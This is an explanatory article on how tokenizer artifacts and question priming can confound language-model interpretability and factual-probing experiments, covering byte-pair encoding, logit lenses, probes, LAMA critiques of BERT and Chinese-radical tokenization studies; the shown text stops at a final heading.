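# Tokenizer Artifacts and Question Priming as Confounds in Language-Model Interpretability Experiments

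## How text becomes tokens, and two ways an experiment can mislead

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a language model between input and output. Given some text, the model computes, for each item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers record these and look for structure in them, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text is about medicine, or traces of a city's name in the middle of the network before the model has written that name.

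A confound is a second cause that would produce the same result as the cause a researcher has in mind. In interpretability experiments, one confound is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model receives it. A pattern in the model's activations may reflect where the text was cut and have little to do with its meaning. Another confound is the researcher's question to the model, because its wording alone may produce the reported word.

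### How a tokenizer is built

A model's vocabulary is made up of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens; Meta's Llama 2 has about 32,000 and Llama 3 about 128,000. A model with a vocabulary of whole words could not represent any word missing from the list. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) solved this problem for machine translation by adapting byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994, to words. Byte-pair encoding is still the most common way to build a tokenizer.

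The algorithm starts from single characters and joins them by frequency. The toy corpus in their paper has "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word begins as a string of letters plus an end-of-word mark, here a raised dot, so "low" is `l o w ·`. The program counts every pair of neighbours across the corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. At first, `e`+`s`, `s`+`t` and `t`+`·` tie for most frequent, with nine occurrences each (six in "newest", three in "widest"), so the program joins whichever it encountered first.

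| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` + `s` | 9 | `es` |
| 2 | `es` + `t` | 9 | `est` |
| 3 | `est` + `·` | 9 | `est·` |
| 4 | `l` + `o` | 7 | `lo` |
| 5 | `lo` + `w` | 7 | `low` |

Five more merges give `ne`, `new`, `newest·`, `low·` and `wi`. The vocabulary now has 21 entries, the eleven starting symbols plus the ten tokens created by merging. "Newest" is now a single token, while the rarer "lower" is still four, `low e r ·`.

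The tokenizer cuts new text by splitting each word into characters and replaying the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes `low est·`. This is its canonical segmentation, the one way the tokenizer normally cuts that string. The vocabulary allows eleven other segmentations, such as `lo w es t ·`, but they almost never appear in the model's input.

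The procedure does not use meaning. `est·` is the English superlative ending, but it became a token because it was frequent. The cuts also depend on the corpus. Sennrich and colleagues trained a tokenizer on another set of four words ("low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider"), and it cuts "lower" into `low er·`.

Small changes in spelling can also make a tokenizer split a word very differently. The program treats a capital letter as a different character from its lowercase form. If the toy tokenizer started with the full alphabet, it would split "Lowest" into `L o w est·`, since the merges that build `low` all begin with a lowercase `l`. Spaces matter for a similar reason. The toy tokenizer marks the end of a word, but Llama 2's marks the space before it, which researchers usually print as an underscore. So `_fish` is the word "fish" after a space, while `mon` is a piece from inside "salmon".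 A word that follows a bracket or hyphen has no such space, so it may become a different token.

Rare names are split the most, because few of their letter pairs are frequent enough to merge. Sennrich and colleagues warned that if each language has its own tokenizer, the same name may be split differently in a text and its translation. When the script changes too, the name may not share any characters with the original. "Обама" has none in common with "Obama", so merges learned from English don't apply to it. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements showing that text in other languages can take up to 13 times as many tokens as the equivalent English.

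Real tokenizers often split words in stranger places than the toy examples suggest. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where an English speaker would split it into "north" and "eastern". None of the four tokens relates to compass points, and "he" and "astern" are English words with other meanings. "Hawaii" becomes `_Hawai i` with its capital and `_ha w ai i` without it. "Patrolling" splits into "pat" and "rolling".

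### Three ways to look at an activation

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

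$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that attention and the MLPs have added since. The token's identity therefore remains part of the sum at every depth, unless a later layer cancels it. This is the basic reason a tokenizer can affect measurements made far above the input.

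After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores called logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried the same last step on the middle layers of GPT-2, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and found that the output often made sense. This is the logit lens:

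$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model already applies before its output. The formula gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

A lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a word without its own token can appear only as one of its pieces. In an example from *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 was processing a sentence that called GPT-3 "an autoregressive language model" and had reached "an aut". Middle layers favoured the token `oreceptor`, while later layers favoured the correct `oregressive`.

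The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They also found that the lens can be biased towards certain tokens. Averaged over a large body of text, its output on GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large model of the same family. A token may therefore rank high in a lens readout because it ranks high regardless of the input. Later lenses correct the activation before the last step. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, as *MicroLens* (2026) summarises it, uses the layer's average linear effect on the top of the network.

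The third tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. In the terms of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the original model $f$ turns an input $x$ into activations $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and the probe $g$ maps those to a property:

$$g: f_\ell(x) \mapsto \hat z.$$

The property might be a part of speech, or whether a sentence is true. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which measures how far the activation points along some direction. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from the activations.

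Researchers have long disputed how much more a successful probe shows. Belinkov stresses that the model may not use what the probe recovers. The probe may also have memorized labels for individual words. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a part-of-speech probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", and likewise for every other common word, without learning anything about grammar. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), measured how well a probe can memorize by giving each word a random label and training the probe to predict it. Barez and colleagues distinguish more generally between a property that one can compute from a representation and a property that the representation encodes.

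### From pieces back to words

Over its first layers, a language model combines word fragments such as `ort` and `astern` into something like a single representation of each whole word. Researchers call this detokenization. It happens at the position of the word's last piece, which is the natural place because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no earlier position has access to the complete word. If models instead worked on fragments in every layer, every claim about what they represent would be suspect.

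Feucht and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict, from the activation at one position, the token at that position and the tokens near it. For most positions, the probes could still recover the current token and the one before it after the early layers. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy on both dropped sharply within those layers. Ordinary multi-token words showed the same drop, but the first and middle tokens of names did not show nearly as large a drop. This suggests that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name. However, when the team used the effect to list the words a model "knows", the method recovered under 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

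Kaplan and colleagues looked for the whole word in the model's activations. They took words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", and forced the tokenizer to split them, for example into `ca` and `ts`. They then used a variant of the logit lens that compares the activation with the model's input embeddings. For 93.2% of the words, the activation at the last piece was closest to the original whole-word token in at least one layer of Llama 2 7B. When typing errors split the words instead, the figure was 66%.

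Words without a token of their own have no vocabulary entry to compare against, so the researchers tested them differently. They copied the activation at the word's last piece into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word twice, with the activation standing in for the word. In most cases the model could reproduce the whole word from an activation taken after three to five layers, although some words took up to 15. The model could not reproduce about 23% of the multi-token words from any layer's activation. The researchers suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, their term for its store of assembled words. The words may also be there in a form the repeating prompt cannot use.

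In the most detailed account of the mechanism, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026), Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2 7B twice on each of several thousand words, once with the word as its canonical single token and once with an artificial split. They compared the two activations near the top of the network by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The activations matched closely for some splits but not for others. Splitting "folder" into `fo` and `lder` gave a similarity of 0.94, while splitting "food" into `fo` and `od` gave only 0.51.

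To find the layers responsible, they copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. In one case, they copied the output of an early attention layer at the second piece of "poor" (`po or`) to the same position in "error" (`err or`), and the activation near the top of the model then resembled "poor". Across all pairs that shared their last piece, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful runs. For pairs that shared their first piece but not their last, replacing the attention output had little effect, while replacing the MLP output in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention carries a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models they tried, within roughly the first third of the layers.

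Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP stage as looking up a stored word, but Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up and down. Their argument looks weaker than they suggest, since scaling a lookup's output would also change the sum smoothly.

Their example of "advanced" shows what happens when the model fails to assemble a word from its tokens. When the word was split into `_ad` and `vanced`, the model predicted words like "technology" next, much as it did for the intact word. When the same letters were split into `_advance` and `d`, it predicted `raft` and `iet`, treating the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The words tested all had a single-token form, however, and the authors leave open whether the model assembles rare words and names, which always arrive in pieces, in the same way.

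What an activation represents therefore depends on the layer and token position where it is measured. In the middle layers, at the last token of a common word, it probably reflects the whole word. In the first layer or two, or at the position of `ort` in "northeastern", it may reflect little more than a fragment. For a sizeable minority of multi-token words, nobody has yet shown that a whole-word representation forms.

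### Two confounds

A tokenizer artifact is a pattern in a model's behaviour or internals that depends on how text is cut into tokens and that a researcher can mistake for a response to meaning. Suppose someone trains a model on the toy tokenizer above, feeds it market reports, and finds a direction in an early layer that is strongly active on "lower" and "lowest" and inactive on most other words. They could mistake this for a "falling prices" direction, but the same tokenizer cuts "flower" into `f low e r ·`. If the direction is just as active in an article about flower shows and inactive on "prices dropped", then it was responding to the token `low`.

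A similar problem can arise with whole words, even when the tokenizer splits no word oddly. A lexical cue is a particular word or token that tends to accompany a topic or behaviour and can stand in for it in a measurement, as "walk" stood in for verbs. For example, a direction that responds to the word "market" will look like a direction for economics on almost any collection of economic texts.

Question priming occurs when the wording of a question or prompt makes certain tokens likely, regardless of the evidence the question is about. Suppose a researcher saves an activation from a model that has just processed a traveller's letter from Paris, gives it to a second model, and asks, "Which city, known for its iron tower, is the writer staying in?" The second model answers "Paris". The activation may have contained the writer's location, but the answer doesn't show that it did, because anyone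 could have answered "Paris" from the question alone.

Real cases are usually less obvious. Even a bare "Which city is it?" favours a few famous places, so guessing those places will score well if many letters in the test set come from them. The biases of the logit lens can have a similar effect even without a question, by raising the scores of some tokens in every readout.

Both examples have the same logical form. The result $R$ is real: the direction did respond to "lower", and the second model did say "Paris". The interesting explanation $M$ (the model represents falling prices, the activation holds the city) predicts $R$. A cheaper explanation $C$ (a shared token, a leading question) predicts it as well, and assumes much less about the inside of the model. How far $R$ should move anyone towards $M$ and away from $C$ depends on the ratio

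$$\frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid C)},$$

and when both explanations make the result almost certain, the ratio is close to 1 and the experiment has hardly moved the question. More examples of the same kind do not help. A thousand further sentences with "lower" in them would all be consistent with either explanation.

The simpler cause does not rule out the more interesting one. A model could represent falling prices and also respond to `low`, and an activation could encode the city even though the question revealed it. To separate the explanations, a researcher needs a case where they predict different results, such as the same meaning in different tokens, or the same question with the activation removed.

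## Facts read out of BERT: names that give the answer away and prompts that do the same

Both confounds turned up in LAMA, a 2019 benchmark meant to measure how many facts a language model has stored. The dispute centred on BERT, which Google released in 2018. When a word in a sentence is hidden, BERT uses the text on both sides to compute a probability for every token that might fill the gap. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts from existing databases into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". If BERT ranked "Florence" above every other candidate, they counted the fact as stored.

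The largest part of LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, called relations, such as place of birth or official language. Each relation has one handwritten prompt and up to 1,000 subjects, the people or things the facts are about. BERT-large, the larger of two versions, ranked the right answer first for 32.3% of these facts. A conventional extraction program that was given sentences stating the facts reached 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace databases built from text, and they treated BERT's score as a lower bound because a better prompt might have raised it.

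Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer, which scored 22.0%. This shows how uneven LAMA's answers are, though the comparison with BERT isn't fair because the baseline uses the test's own answer counts. They also warned that BERT might not be succeeding "for the right reasons" and could have learned only which words tend to occur together.

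### Only one-token answers

LAMA includes a fact only if its answer is a single token. Longer answers would have required the researchers to choose how to generate and score several tokens, and those choices would have affected the results. The answer also had to be on a shared list of about 21,000 tokens, because the researchers were comparing models with different vocabularies. The models' tokenizers therefore limited which facts LAMA could test.

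*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) shows how arbitrary this is. "Togo" is one token in the version of BERT that ignores capitals and two in the version that keeps them, `To` and `##go` (`##` marks a piece that continues a word). A test limited to one-token answers would exclude 27% of the names of UN member countries in the first version and 32% in the second. The paper reports 88% for RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, but that figure depends on whether one looks up each name with or without a space before it.

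The rule also makes the test easier, because tokenizers give whole tokens to frequent words, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better where the answers were common in its training text. A good score on the remaining facts is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would do on the excluded ones, such as the capital of Brunei, Bandar Seri Begawan.

### Names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT often answered from the look of a name. They asked it for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, "English" for Annick Alane and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. A stranger might also guess Italian and Spanish from the surnames Ceccaldi and Lopez. BERT may have got Marais right in the same way, since Jean is a common French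 name.

To find out how much this mattered, they removed the questions with helpful names. Their first filter deletes any question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Who makes the Apple Watch?" BERT can answer these by copying a word from the question. The filter removed 12% of all questions.

The second filter, for questions about people, puts each part of a person's name into a new prompt, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". For birthplaces and nationalities, the prompt asks for a city or a country instead. If the right answer to the original question is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the question. The questions left after both filters make up LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names".

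BERT-base, the smaller version, scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. (These averages include three relations from another source, so they differ a little from other published scores.) The effect varied enormously between relations:

| Relation | Questions before | Questions after | BERT-base before | BERT-base after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 73.9% | 74.8% |
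| Native language | 977 | 415 | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 85.6% | 31.4% |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 61.6% | 5.0% |

BERT's apparent skill at saying what things are named after was almost entirely copying, as in "Christmas Island is named after Christmas".

Most of BERT's nine-point loss seems to come from the names, rather than from the remaining questions being harder. Poerner and colleagues also built a version of BERT that receives one vector for each subject in place of the pieces of its name. They learned these vectors from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model got information about Jean Marais without seeing how the name is spelled. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% on the remaining questions.

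Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how far one can get on LAMA with no language model at all. They fitted a simple classifier, naive Bayes, to a separate collection of about a thousand facts per relation. For a relation $r$ and a subject whose name consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, such a classifier chooses the answer $o$ that maximises

$$P(o \mid r)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid o, r).$$

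The first factor is how common the answer is for that relation, regardless of the subject. The others measure how typical the name's tokens are of subjects with that answer. The first factor alone gave the right answer 17.3% of the time, and adding the tokens raised this to 24.6%. On manufacturers the classifier reached 62.0%, since it could learn that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. BERT-base scored 31.1% on the same benchmark, which is less impressive given that counting tokens gets about 25%. However, BERT may not work the way the classifier does, and it was not trained on the collection of facts.

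### Prompts

The first factor in that formula does not depend on the subject, and a prompt alone might supply something like it. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding both the subject and the answer, which turned "Dante was born in ___" into "___ was born in ___". BERT still assigns a probability to every city, even though the prompt names no one. They compared this prompt-only distribution with the distribution of BERT's answers when the subjects were included. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

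Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, describe this work as showing that the prompt dominates BERT's answers. The correlation of 0.6 is too weak to show that, because it leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and BERT gave five different answers for Poerner's five actors with the same prompt. The correlation also compares whole distributions, not individual answers. If BERT knew everyone's birthplace, and most people in LAMA were born in a few cities that are also common in BERT's training text, the two distributions would look alike even though every answer depended on the subject.

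Cao and colleagues built a more telling test, WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with each answer in a relation correct equally often, so BERT can't score well by guessing common answers. BERT's precision fell by nearly half, from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Some of that drop may instead come from the rarer answers that balancing brings in, which BERT has probably learned less about.

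Xu and colleagues measured this more directly. For each relation, they took the answer that BERT-base ranked first with the subject hidden and gave that answer every time. It was right for 5.2% of LAMA's facts, while BERT-base with the subjects in place was right for 37.1%. (Both tests allowed only answers of the right type, such as cities for birthplaces, which makes the task easier.) So most of BERT's correct answers were not simply the prompt's most likely word, though the prompt could still have affected BERT's choice among other candidates.

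Priming is much stronger when a program searches for prompts that raise the score. Zhong and colleagues describe one such search, for a prompt about the positions people have held. It produced the words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and with that prompt BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. Their own method, which tunes vectors instead of words, produced some correct answers even from a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which cannot have stored any facts.

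One misleading word in a prompt can be enough to change BERT's answer. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model answered "talk".

### One prompt through both tests

LAMA's religion prompts have the form "Albanians is affiliated with the ___ religion", with the grammar uncorrected. The first name filter deletes only six of the 473 religion questions, and Poerner and colleagues did not apply the second filter to them, so nearly all of these questions look sound by the name test.

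With the subject hidden, the prompt becomes "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion". Xu and colleagues found that BERT-base then puts about 90% of its probability on "Christian". For a subject who is Christian, BERT would therefore give the correct answer whether it had stored the fact or had no information about the subject. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is close to 1, so the correct answer is almost no evidence of a stored fact.

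An answer of "Muslim" would be more informative, because the prompt alone wouldn't produce it. It would have to come from the subject, through either a stored fact or an association with the name. For "Albanians", LAMA's expected answer is "Muslim", but BERT-base answered "Christian". When Xu and colleagues corrected for the prompt's effect, the answer changed to "Muslim". BERT had apparently learned some connection that the prompt's effect outweighed, so priming can lower a score as well as raise it.

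### What the tests left standing

One reply to Poerner and colleagues is that guessing from names also takes knowledge. BERT had to learn from text that Jean is a French name, and the second filter relies on BERT having learned this. The reply supports the claim that BERT has picked up useful regularities about the world, but not the claim that it has stored facts such as Jean Marais's native language, which LAMA was supposed to count. If BERT had stored such facts, it would not have called Ceccaldi a native speaker of Italian.

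Another reply is that BERT still predicts some facts after filtering. BERT-base did as well on "capital of" after filtering as before. Zhong and colleagues also removed every LAMA fact that any of three models could predict from a separate collection of facts. These models were the naive Bayes classifier and two BERT networks with some or all of their original training erased. On the remaining 23,493 facts, ordinary BERT-base with handwritten prompts still scored 24.3%. The researchers concede that a better model might predict some of those from the separate collection too, but BERT probably does store a good number of facts.

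Deleting a question also doesn't show that BERT hasn't stored the answer. The 20.2% on LAMA-UHN is therefore a score on a particular set of questions, not the share of facts BERT has stored.

Filtering out helpful names also leaves the answers unevenly distributed. On the part of LAMA-UHN that Zhong and colleagues used, always giving the most common answer scored 23.8%, slightly more than BERT-base's 21.8%. WIKI-UNI evens out the answers but was not designed to remove helpful names.

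### Testing without the evidence, before and after LAMA

Hiding the subject adapted an older kind of test, in which researchers withheld part of the input. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, they had trained models on the questions alone. These models often did far better than chance, because some answers, such as the colour of a banana, can be guessed without the picture. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Models given only the hypothesis also did well, partly because the people who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "not". In reading comprehension, researchers withheld the passage.

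*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which trains models on text with placeholders in place of names, cites a similar scheme that Hermann and colleagues used for reading comprehension in 2015.

Later work on stored facts has adopted most of these fixes. Wiland and colleagues combined several in BEAR, their successor to LAMA. They removed subjects with revealing names, used each answer equally often within a relation and wrote three prompts for each relation. They also dropped the one-token rule, as Kalo and Fichtel had done in 2022 with their KAMEL benchmark. BEAR puts each candidate answer into a full sentence and checks which sentence the model assigns the highest probability, so "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" can be compared with the same sentence ending in "Bandar Seri Begawan".

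BERT-base scored 18.4% on BEAR, where random choice would give 4.7%, and Llama 2 13B scored 66.9%. BERT-base was still very sensitive to wording. On one relation about capitals, its accuracy fell by roughly 80% when the prompt referred to a "governmental seat" instead of a capital, while Llama 2 showed no comparable drop. Wiland and colleagues think BERT's training text may have covered too narrow a range of writing styles, since much of it was Wikipedia.

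*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented names for the people in its questions so that a familiar name can't hint at a country or culture.

Some newer models still use shortcuts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the underlying figures, such as each river's length. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, surface cues such as popularity and order of mention predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own figures when those figures were reliable.

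The same mixture of recall and guessing can distort experiments on a model's internals. In 2022 Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in the MLPs of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject so that the correct answer becomes less likely, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones make it likely again. They tested 1,209 facts that the model had completed correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that 510 of those completions probably rested on cues in the name or prompt.

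They then built separate sets of examples for recalled facts, answers from cues and unstable guesses. The cue-based set used invented people, about whom the model could have stored nothing. Causal tracing gave a clear peak at the subject's last token only for the recalled facts. No position stood out for cue-based answers, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. When the researchers mixed the sets in roughly equal parts, the average still showed the original peak, although two thirds of the examples came from sets without it. Meng and colleagues' conclusion was right for recalled facts, but averaging over correct answers had made it look more general than it was. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting was imperfect. Their filters can detect an available cue but not whether the model used it, and some doubtful examples remained in the sets.

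## Chinese characters and word endings: when shared tokens track meaning by accident

BERT could guess that Jean Marais spoke French because many French people have names like his. The written form of ordinary words also reveals some of their meaning. English words ending in "-ing" are mostly verb forms, and "study" and "student" look alike because they have the same historical root. A tokenizer merges letters that often occur together, regardless of meaning, but many strings are common because speakers reuse them in related words. Words that share a token therefore tend to be related.

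This confound is hard to see because shared tokens correlate with meaning. A model that relies on the tokens is often right, so its answers look as if they came from the meaning. If the tokens had nothing to do with meaning, the model would make obvious mistakes.

### How much tokens reveal

Haslett and Cai (2025) measured the correlation in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* They collected about 26,000 common words in each of 41 languages and split them with the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each language and tokenizer, they drew 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which both begin with GPT-4's `_bat`. As controls, they used 100,000 pairs that share a string of letters about as long as a token, such as "baton" and "glutton", which share "ton", and 100,000 random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog".

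They scored each pair with FastText and word2vec, two older programs that give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In Tagalog, the average cosine similarity was 0.201 for pairs that share a GPT-4 token, 0.178 for pairs that share a string of matching length and 0.135 for random pairs. Pairs that share a token therefore scored 1.13 times as high as the length-matched pairs and 1.49 times as high as the random pairs. Averaged over the three tokenizers and every language except English, these ratios were 1.12 and 1.52 with FastText, and 1.08 and 1.57 with word2vec. So most of the advantage over random pairs comes from sharing any string of letters, and the tokenizer's choice of strings adds a smaller amount.

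FastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters, which could have inflated the similarity of words that share a token, so the agreement with word2vec matters. Human similarity ratings, available for 13 of the languages, supported the same conclusion.

A token can carry information about meaning without looking like a meaningful part of a word. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "encodings" into `enc` and `odings`, but `enc` also begins the related word "encodified". Haslett and Cai looked at pairs of words that share both a token and a morpheme, the smallest meaningful unit of a word, such as "pre-" or "school". With GPT-4's tokenizer, the shared token and the shared morpheme were spelled the same in only 32% of cases. Words that shared a token were also more similar than words that didn't, by both sets of vectors, even when they had no morpheme in common. But the software that identified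 the morphemes makes mistakes, so it may have missed some that the words shared.

The correlation also depends on the language and tokenizer. GPT-2's tokens were more informative than strings of the same length only in the 26 languages that use the Latin alphabet, while GPT-4o's were more informative in nearly all 41 languages.

None of this shows that a model uses the information. Haslett and Cai compared GPT-4's scores on a knowledge test in 27 languages with how informative its tokens were in each, but they could not separate the effect of the tokens from other differences between the languages, such as how much text each has on the web. A better test needs words whose tokens do not match their meanings, of which Chinese has thousands.

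### Radicals and bytes

Chinese characters contain components called radicals, and a semantic radical often hints at the character's meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎) both have the grass radical (艹) at the top. A language model that reads text does not receive the strokes. Its tokenizer starts from bytes in UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, which represents most Chinese characters with three bytes each. In hexadecimal notation, where two digits stand for one byte, the two characters are:

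- 茶 (tea): `e8 8c b6`
- 茎 (stem): `e8 8c 8e`

The characters for tea and stem share their first two bytes because Unicode orders Chinese characters by radical, so those with the same radical usually have nearby numbers. The last byte has only 64 possible values, so the first two bytes stay the same for runs of 64 characters. Tea is number 33,590 and stem is number 33,550, and both fall in the run from 33,536 to 33,599. GPT-4's tokenizer has merged the frequent pair `e8 8c` into one token, so both characters begin with that token.

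The runs of 64 do not line up with the radicals, though. One run contains the last of the horse characters and the first of the bone characters, so "camel" (骆), which has the horse radical, shares its first two bytes with "tailbone" (骶) but not with some other horse characters.

Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used 4,895 Chinese characters to calculate how often characters that share bytes or tokens also share a semantic radical. Two random characters have the same radical about 2% of the time, compared with 84% for characters with the same first two bytes. For characters that begin with the same token, the rate is 70% in GPT-4, 92% in Llama 3 and 94% in GPT-4o. A program that only compared first tokens could therefore appear to recognize many shared radicals.

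### Separating the token from the radical

Haslett separated the two with a crossed design, which includes every combination of same or different radical and same or different first token. Each set has one key character and four others to compare it with, chosen to be similar in frequency. This is a set for GPT-4o, with "camel" (`e9 aa` + `86`) as the key character:

| Compared with 骆 (camel) | Tokens | Same radical? | Same first token? |
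|---|---|---|---|
| 骐 (spotted horse) | `e9 aa` + `90` | yes | yes |
| 骶 (tailbone) | `e9 aa` + `b6` | no | yes |
| 驸 (extra horse) | `e9 a9` + `b8` | yes | no |
| 隼 (falcon) | `e9 9a` + `bc` | no | no |

Only the rows for "tailbone" and "extra horse" can distinguish a model that recognises radicals from one that only compares tokens. The two models would give opposite answers for those rows but the same answers for "spotted horse" and "falcon". A random sample would contain few distinguishing cases, because about 94 of every 100 pairs that begin with the same GPT-4o token would also have the same radical.

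Let $m_{tr}$ be a model's average response in one row, where $t$ is 1 if the first token is shared and $r$ is 1 if the radical is shared. The effect of each factor is its average effect across the two settings of the other:

$$E_{\text{token}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{11}-m_{01})+(m_{10}-m_{00})\big], \qquad E_{\text{radical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{11}-m_{10})+(m_{01}-m_{00})\big].$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $m_{10}-m_{01}$, the "tailbone" row minus the "extra horse" row. The rows where token and radical agree cancel out.

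Haslett gave three tasks to GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In the first, the model judged whether two characters contain the same semantic radical, and Haslett measured how likely it was to answer "Yes". In the second, the model rated how similar two characters are in meaning, from 1 to 5, with no mention of radicals in the prompt. In the third, it picked the odd one out of five characters. Four of them shared both a radical and a first token, and the fifth came from one of the four rows.

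The first prompt may have primed the model to answer "Yes". Before asking about radicals, it asked whether both items were Chinese characters and supplied the answer, "Yes, they are". This wording was the same for all four rows, so it can't explain the differences between them.

The table gives the estimated effects in two of the tasks, in percentage points. A positive number in the radical task means the model answered "Yes" more often, and a negative number in the odd-one-out task means it picked the fifth character less often.

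| Model | Radical task: same token | Radical task: same radical | Odd one out: same token | Odd one out: same radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +22.4 | +56.8 | −29.4 | −44.8 |
| GPT-4o | +54.2 | +36.5 | −45.5 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | +43.4 | +18.7 | −42.5 | −23.9 |

These estimates also adjust for how similar the characters' FastText vectors are. FastText doesn't break single characters into parts, so the adjustment accounts for the possibility that characters with the same first token have closer meanings.

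For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the token mattered more than the radical. They were more likely to say that two characters shared a radical when only the token matched than when only the radical did. In the odd-one-out task, they were more likely to reject a character that shared only the radical with the others than one that shared only the token.

A shared first token also raised the similarity ratings of all three models, by about 0.26 points for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1. This result is the most relevant to claims about meaning because the question did not direct the models to the parts of a character.

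All three models also responded to the radical when the token was held constant, so they had some real knowledge of radicals. In GPT-4, the radical had a larger effect than the token. Haslett attributes this difference between the models to the test items. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 89% of the 4,895 characters, including many common ones, while GPT-4o's splits only 57%, which tend to be rare. The models may rely more on tokens when they have learned little about a character, but the study did not vary frequency separately to test this.

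### Single-token characters and word endings

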